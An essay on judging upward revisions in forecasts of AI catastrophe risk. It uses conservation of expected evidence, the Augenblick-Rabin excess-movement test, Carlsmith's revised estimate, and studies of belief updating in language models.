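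Anyone deciding how much effort to put into preventing a catastrophe also needs at least a rough estimate of its probability. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) says he joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute because he doesn't know how worried he should be. He calculates that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. That is right if he means 0.1 percentage points. If he means 0.1% of an existing 10% risk, the figure is about 820,000. The inputs are guesses, but people who refuse to write them down still have to decide how much effort to make, and their decision will imply some view of the odds.

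The lack of past extinctions doesn't make all hunches equally good. Giving a catastrophe a 10% chance within one year and 5% within three is a mistake that anyone can spot without data, because the three years include the first. There is also some evidence about who to listen to. Todd's comparison favours AI experts over superforecasters and the public on the speed of AI progress, which bears on when dangerous systems might arrive. It is much weaker evidence on whether those systems would kill anyone, and on that question Narayanan and Kapoor may well be right. A vivid warning in words would draw attention away from the harms AI is already causing, just as a percentage does.

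The critics are right that Hubinger's 10% is weak evidence of how dangerous AI is, though it is good evidence of what he thinks. Axios notes that people inside a lab can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while the public hears something closer to a measurement. Christiano expressed that uncertainty honestly when he said "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", which gave only the rough size of the number. EconoTimes still reported that he had assigned a takeover a 10% chance.

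## When a run of upward revisions shows a mistake

Suppose that in January 2023 Gita put the chance of an AI catastrophe by the end of 2070 at 5%, then raised it to 10%, 20% and 40% in the next three Januaries. A critic might say that anyone could have predicted these increases, so she should have raised her estimate sooner. Someone else might reply that careful forecasters produce such runs all the time.

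### Drifting and jumping

Yudkowsky, who named conservation of expected evidence, criticized slow, predictable updating in a scathing Facebook post. He wrote that a slightly better reasoner spends a lifetime watching other people move slowly towards opinions the reasoner reached six years earlier. If you jump ahead, he argued, your own opinions then follow "a random epistemic walk like a sane person with self-respect", and nobody can guess how they will change next. He also wondered whether forecasters on the website Metaculus would do better if they predicted what their own forecast would be in three years. The AI researcher Connor Leahy made the same complaint as advice, "just update all the way, bro", on Twitter.

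The question about three years' time is useful because forecasters who expect, on average, to give a higher probability by then than they give now are contradicting themselves. People do make this mistake. In 2023 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith read about an experiment in which 25 AI characters lived in a simulated village, and he felt himself taking more seriously the idea that he lives in a simulation too. But he had learned almost nothing new, because a friend had told him months earlier that such simulations were coming and he hadn't doubted it.

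Greg Lewis, who wrote a long defence of forecasters whose credences drift, replies that the rule fixes only the average of future credences. In January 2022, Metaculus gave Emmanuel Macron about a 60% chance of re-election as French president. If a forecaster at 60% has weighed the evidence well, the next poll or scandal will probably favour Macron. Lewis suggests that good news might raise her credence to 63% and bad news might lower it to 54%. If good news has a two-in-three chance, the average is still 60%, as the rule requires. Her credence will probably rise, and then probably rise again, but she would be overconfident if she went straight to 100%.

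This defence works less well for Gita. Macron was the favourite, and evidence tends to favour the truth, so someone at 60% should expect to drift up, while someone at 5% should usually expect to drift down. Exceptions include the boat approaching a probable waterfall and a forecaster who expects a catastrophe unless researchers first learn to control advanced AI. Gita may hold a view like that, but she would have to state it to use this defence.

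Lewis also objects to the boast in Yudkowsky's post. Suppose a well-calibrated crowd gives 90% to each of ten events, you give 99% to each, and nine of them happen. The crowd moves towards you in nine cases out of ten as the evidence comes in, which makes you look prescient even though you are the worse forecaster. On the Brier score, which is the average squared error of the forecasts, where lower is better, the crowd gets 0.090 and you get 0.098, because your larger error on the one miss outweighs your smaller errors on the nine hits.

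A drift is compatible with good reasoning, but it can still be evidence of bad reasoning. One reader replied to Lewis that sluggish updating is a common fault, and guessed that the drifts on Metaculus were about twice as likely if forecasters were sluggish as if they were updating correctly, though the reader admitted making that figure up. If it is right, someone who thought there was a 20% chance that Gita was sluggish should raise it to 33% after seeing her record. That is a reason to look more closely at her reasoning, but not enough to conclude that it is faulty.

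In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) had 500 people judge which of two equally likely possibilities was true after seeing a clue of known reliability. When the clue was right less than 60% of the time, people revised their beliefs too much, and they treated the weakest clues as about twice as strong as they were. When it was right more than two-thirds of the time, they revised too little. Prices in betting and financial markets similarly moved too much long before the outcome and too little close to it. This suggests that Gita is most likely to be updating too slowly if her rises all go back to one striking event, and more likely to be overreacting if they follow a stream of minor news stories.

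"Update all the way" is bad advice when the upward revisions come from counting the same evidence more than once. Suppose five colleagues tell Gita, one after another, that they have become worried about AI, and she doubles her odds each time, which takes her credence from 10% to 78%. If she then finds out that all five had read the same report, and that the report justifies only one doubling, she should lower her credence to 18% rather than raise it further to where the trend seems to lead.

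### Carlsmith's 5%

Carlsmith's estimate is a clear case of a rise that revealed a mistake. In a 2021 report, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI by 2070 at 5%. Soon afterwards he more than doubled that estimate.

The report also gave a 65% chance that by 2070 people would develop advanced AI systems that can plan and act on their own. If nearly all the danger comes from such systems, the two figures imply that the chance of catastrophe once they exist is 5 / 65, or about 8%. Carlsmith tried to imagine facing machines that surpass people in science, strategy and persuasion while being 92% confident that there would be no catastrophe. He decided that he would be much more frightened than that, and that he mostly trusted the judgment of his future self, who would be there to see it. If he kept the 65%, he needed to expect a credence of only 15.4% in that situation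 for his overall figure to reach 10%, which he could have worked out on the day he published the report.

By the rule, Carlsmith should have thought in 2021 that he had less than an even chance of ever doubling his estimate. He accepts that he may have since received enough bad news to justify the change, but he thinks he may simply have been wrong. He advises people in that position to say "oops" and move to the better number at once, even if it makes their earlier self look like a bad Bayesian.

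Carlsmith takes Thorstad's estimate of the risk, one in five million, and imagines someone with that number who later finds 20% reasonable. This million-fold rise violates the ceiling, but the violation shows only that at least one of the two numbers is wrong. Doubting that any evidence could have been so strong is therefore not enough reason to settle on 1% as a compromise. The first number may be the mistake, since very small numbers are often wrong because nobody thought hard about them. A friend asked for the probability that the next president will be a potato may say one in 10⁵⁰ and then, a second later, one in 10⁴⁰, without having received any new evidence.

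People could also excuse any panic by saying that their earlier estimate was a mistake. Carlsmith warns that an earlier self may have considered something that the later self overlooks. The correction is most convincing when the person can identify the error, as Carlsmith could. His 5% didn't fit with his 65% or with how worried he expected to be.

### Measuring movement against uncertainty

Few people explain their estimates in as much detail as Carlsmith. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) devised a test that needs only the estimates themselves. It compares how much a person's credence has moved with how much more certain they have become.

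*Movement* is the sum of the squares of all the changes in the credence. *Uncertainty* is p(1 − p), where p is the credence. It is 0.25 at 50%, where a person is least sure, and zero at 0% and 100%. For anyone who obeys conservation of expected evidence, over any period:

Expected movement = expected fall in p(1 − p)

The equation means that people who keep changing their minds should, on average, be becoming more certain. It holds because, for a single change from p to q, movement minus the fall in uncertainty, which Augenblick and Rabin call *excess movement*, simplifies to (2p − 1)(p − q). The average of q has to be p, so the average of the expression is zero. Kwa's budget of 0.25 for a forecaster who starts at 50% and ends up certain is a special case.

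Gita's record gives the following figures.

| Revision | Movement | Fall in uncertainty | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 10% | 0.0025 | −0.0425 | 0.045 |
| 10% to 20% | 0.0100 | −0.0700 | 0.080 |
| 20% to 40% | 0.0400 | −0.0800 | 0.120 |
| Total | 0.0525 | −0.1925 | 0.245 |

The negative numbers mean that her uncertainty rose, from 0.0475 to 0.24. She has revised her credence three times and is less certain than when she started, so her excess is positive, and it is large for someone who started at 5%.

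But a perfect reasoner could have the same record. In one of Augenblick and Rabin's examples, a politician will win if he gets through the last three days of a campaign without a gaffe. If the chance of a gaffe is 50% each day, his chance of winning starts at one in eight and doubles each day he avoids one. Gita might be in a similar position. Suppose that in 2023 she thought each of the next three years had a 50% chance of bringing proof that the danger wasn't real, and that her credence should double in any year without such proof.

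| When the proof arrives | Probability | Movement | Fall in uncertainty | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 50% | 0.0025 | 0.0475 | −0.045 |
| Second year | 25% | 0.0125 | 0.0475 | −0.035 |
| Third year | 12.5% | 0.0525 | 0.0475 | 0.005 |
| Not in these years | 12.5% | 0.0525 | −0.1925 | 0.245 |
| Average | | 0.0175 | 0.0175 | 0 |

Her actual record is the fourth row. It had a one-in-eight chance of occurring even if she reasoned well, so we can't tell from the test whether she was unlucky or reasoning badly.

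A single record can fail the test only if it is extremely volatile. Someone who starts at 5% and reasons well has at most a 5% chance of ever accumulating movement of 0.95, which is equivalent to 95 changes of ten points each. Gita has accumulated 0.0525. Averaging over many records makes the test more powerful, and for that version Augenblick and Rabin recommend a total movement of at least 3, which would take 58 independent forecasters with histories like Gita's.

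The excess-movement test is also poor at detecting drift itself. It picks up a tendency to return towards 50%, and Gita scores high because her credence rose from near zero towards the middle. Someone who went from 50% to 90% in steps of ten points would drift just as steadily but get an excess of −0.12. The test is even worse at detecting a bad starting figure. Augenblick and Rabin simulated forecasters who started at 60% when they should have started at 50%, but handled all later evidence correctly. With 100 records, the excess-movement test flagged an error 6% of the time, barely more than its false-alarm rate. A simple check of whether the average change was zero flagged one 52% of the time. If Carlsmith's only fault was his first number, the simple check would be the better test, though it too would need many cases.

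Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to 3,408 volunteers who made almost 600,000 forecasts about 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The forecasts moved 20% more than the volunteers' gains in certainty justified. This seems to be a lasting trait, since people with a high excess in the first half of a year tended to have one in the second half too. In Augenblick and Rabin's models, people who underreact to news move too little, and people who overreact or forget what they knew before move too much. So underreaction was not the main fault in this group, which gives some support to Lewis's guess that weaker forecasters tend to give too much weight to recent information.

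### Errors that look predictable afterwards

Forecasters can also drift in one direction for decades without misreading any evidence. American interest rates mostly fell between 1981 and 2019, and professional forecasters kept overestimating them. Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021) calculate in *Learning About the Long Run* that year-ahead forecasts of the rate on three-month government debt were 0.7 percentage points too high on average. The errors tended to persist from one quarter to the next. Economists have usually concluded that such forecasters are irrational or lack some relevant information.

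Another explanation, from Farmer and colleagues, is that nobody knows the true process that drives interest rates. They simulated forecasters who apply Bayes' rule perfectly but have to learn about that process as they go. The forecasters start in 1951 believing that changes in interest rates probably won't last, which was reasonable at the time because rates had been quite stable for most of American history. They make much the same errors as the professionals when given the real data.

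In a further simulation, Farmer and colleagues set the true process themselves, so they could measure how fast the forecasters learned it. After almost 70 years, the forecasters were still far from the truth, because changes from one quarter to the next reveal little about changes over decades. Those whose starting beliefs were correct on average made no systematic errors, and those who started out wrong in the opposite direction made the opposite errors. None of them could have used their past mistakes to forecast better, since they had already learned all they could from the same data. At every point, they expected their future errors to show no pattern.

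A smaller example shows how this fits with conservation of expected evidence. Hugo gives a 20% chance that AI is on a fast track and 80% that it is on a slow one. Every year brings either impressive or disappointing results. Impressive results have a 60% chance on the fast track and a 40% chance on the slow one. His credence in the fast track should rise to 27% after an impressive year and fall to 14% after a disappointing one, which average 20% when weighted by how likely he thinks each result is. Over ten years, his credence will climb to 39% on average if AI is on the fast track, and fall to 15% on average if it isn't. Weighted by his starting credences, those also average 20%. But people looking back from a world on the fast track see only the climb, and they may wonder why he didn't predict it.

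Many people who have become more worried about AI could say the same. Earlier waves of enthusiasm for AI had ended in disappointment, so it was reasonable to start out doubtful and let the results change your mind. But this defence works only for people whom the results surprised. If someone predicted in 2023 exactly how good AI would be by 2026, and their estimated probability of catastrophe rose eightfold when the prediction came true, they can't claim to have been learning about the speed of progress.

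### The same tests on language models

Researchers have started to use these tests on AI systems, which can answer thousands of questions and so provide a much larger sample than one person's p(doom). *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) examines whether reasoning entrenches a language model's first opinion. Six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, worked through forecasting questions, debates about values from an online forum, and decisions on whether a conference should accept a scientific paper. A separate model read the reasoning and rated, from 0 to 1, how strongly each step supported a given answer.

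The Martingale Score is the slope of a line that predicts the change in a belief from the belief held before, and it should be zero. A score of 0.1 means that if a model starts at 80% on one question and 30% on another, its belief on the first will on average move five points further upwards at each step than its belief on the second. Lewis's point about skew doesn't affect the score, because the score averages the sizes of the changes instead of only counting how many go up or down.

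When the models reasoned step by step, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions. It averaged 0.037 for forecasting and 0.103 for debates about values. Telling the models to think critically made little difference. But when two copies of a model debated a forecasting question, none of the 18 scores was statistically distinguishable from zero.

A positive score could mean that the models' first answers were underconfident and that they were right to become more confident. The forecasting results count against this, because setups with scores further from zero tended to have worse Brier scores. He and colleagues did not find the same link for the conference papers, and they suggest that acceptance decisions are too noisy a standard of truth. Their study covers only what models do while thinking, without new outside evidence.

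Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, tested how models' beliefs change when new evidence does come in. Five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose batches of experiments to find, for example, the best ingredients for a chemical reaction. They saw each batch's results before choosing the next, for up to ten rounds. Another model estimated their beliefs from their written reasoning, and Akke and colleagues applied both the excess-movement test and the Martingale Score to these estimates.

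The findings were the reverse of those in the earlier study. Excess movement was positive and the Martingale Score negative at every step, so the models were overreacting to new data. The first results moved their beliefs about three times as much as later ones. This held even when the researchers replaced the chemical names with meaningless labels, which left the models little prior knowledge to use.

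Akke and colleagues also corrected a flaw in both tests. If a measurement of someone's belief is too high by chance, the next one will probably be lower, and a rational person will seem to be overreacting. They still found overreaction after allowing for this. The flaw can't easily explain the positive scores in the earlier study either, since random error pushes the score down. Random error does matter for p(doom), because people often give round numbers that depend on their mood, so some of the movement in their published estimates is noise.

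### Checking a run of revisions

The best approach to one person's record is to look for specific mistakes. Gita should first check that her four numbers are about the same proposition. They all have the same deadline, the end of 2070, but in 2023 she may have meant only extinction, and by 2026 she may have also included a takeover that people survive.

Then she should remove the effect of passing time. Surviving can only lower an estimate with a fixed deadline. If she originally spread her 5% evenly over the years to 2070, three years without a catastrophe should have lowered it to 4.7%. The rise she has to explain therefore starts from 4.7% rather than 5%.

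Next, she should list what she learned in those three years and ask how surprising each item was. To go from 4.7% to 40%, she needs evidence that is about 13.5 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. News that she expected can't raise her estimate much. Three developments in a row that she had each given an 80% chance could have raised it to at most 9.2%. She should also check whether several items have the same origin, like the five colleagues who had read one report.

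Finally, she can compare the rise with the 1/x ceiling. Provided that no catastrophe came first, her chance of being at 40% or more in 2026 was at most 4.7 / 40, or about 12%. Such a rise would be unusual, but not suspicious if her list contains real surprises. If she would have said in 2023 that she had an even chance of ending up at 40%, however, her estimate then should have been at least 20%.

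If the list doesn't justify the rise, she has to re-examine her reasons for both figures. If she can say what was wrong with the 5%, as Carlsmith could, she should keep the higher number and stop worrying about her consistency. If she has counted the same evidence several times, she should lower her estimate. If she notices that she is still holding back from a conclusion she already accepts, Leahy's advice is right for her.

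Upward revisions by many forecasters may be no stronger evidence of a mistake than one forecaster's, because people who follow AI see the same product launches and read the same reports. In November 2026, for example, both Christiano and Kokotajlo's group cited findings by METR. If fifty forecasters had all gone from 5% to 40%, each on separate evidence, the chance of this happening to fifty good reasoners would be less than one in 10⁴⁵. If all fifty were responding to the same news, the chance could be as high as one in eight, the same as for Gita alone. Augenblick and Rabin adjusted their statistics on geopolitical forecasters because people forecasting the same event tend to move together. They had 291 events to compare, whereas everyone who estimates the chance of an AI catastrophe is forecasting the same one.
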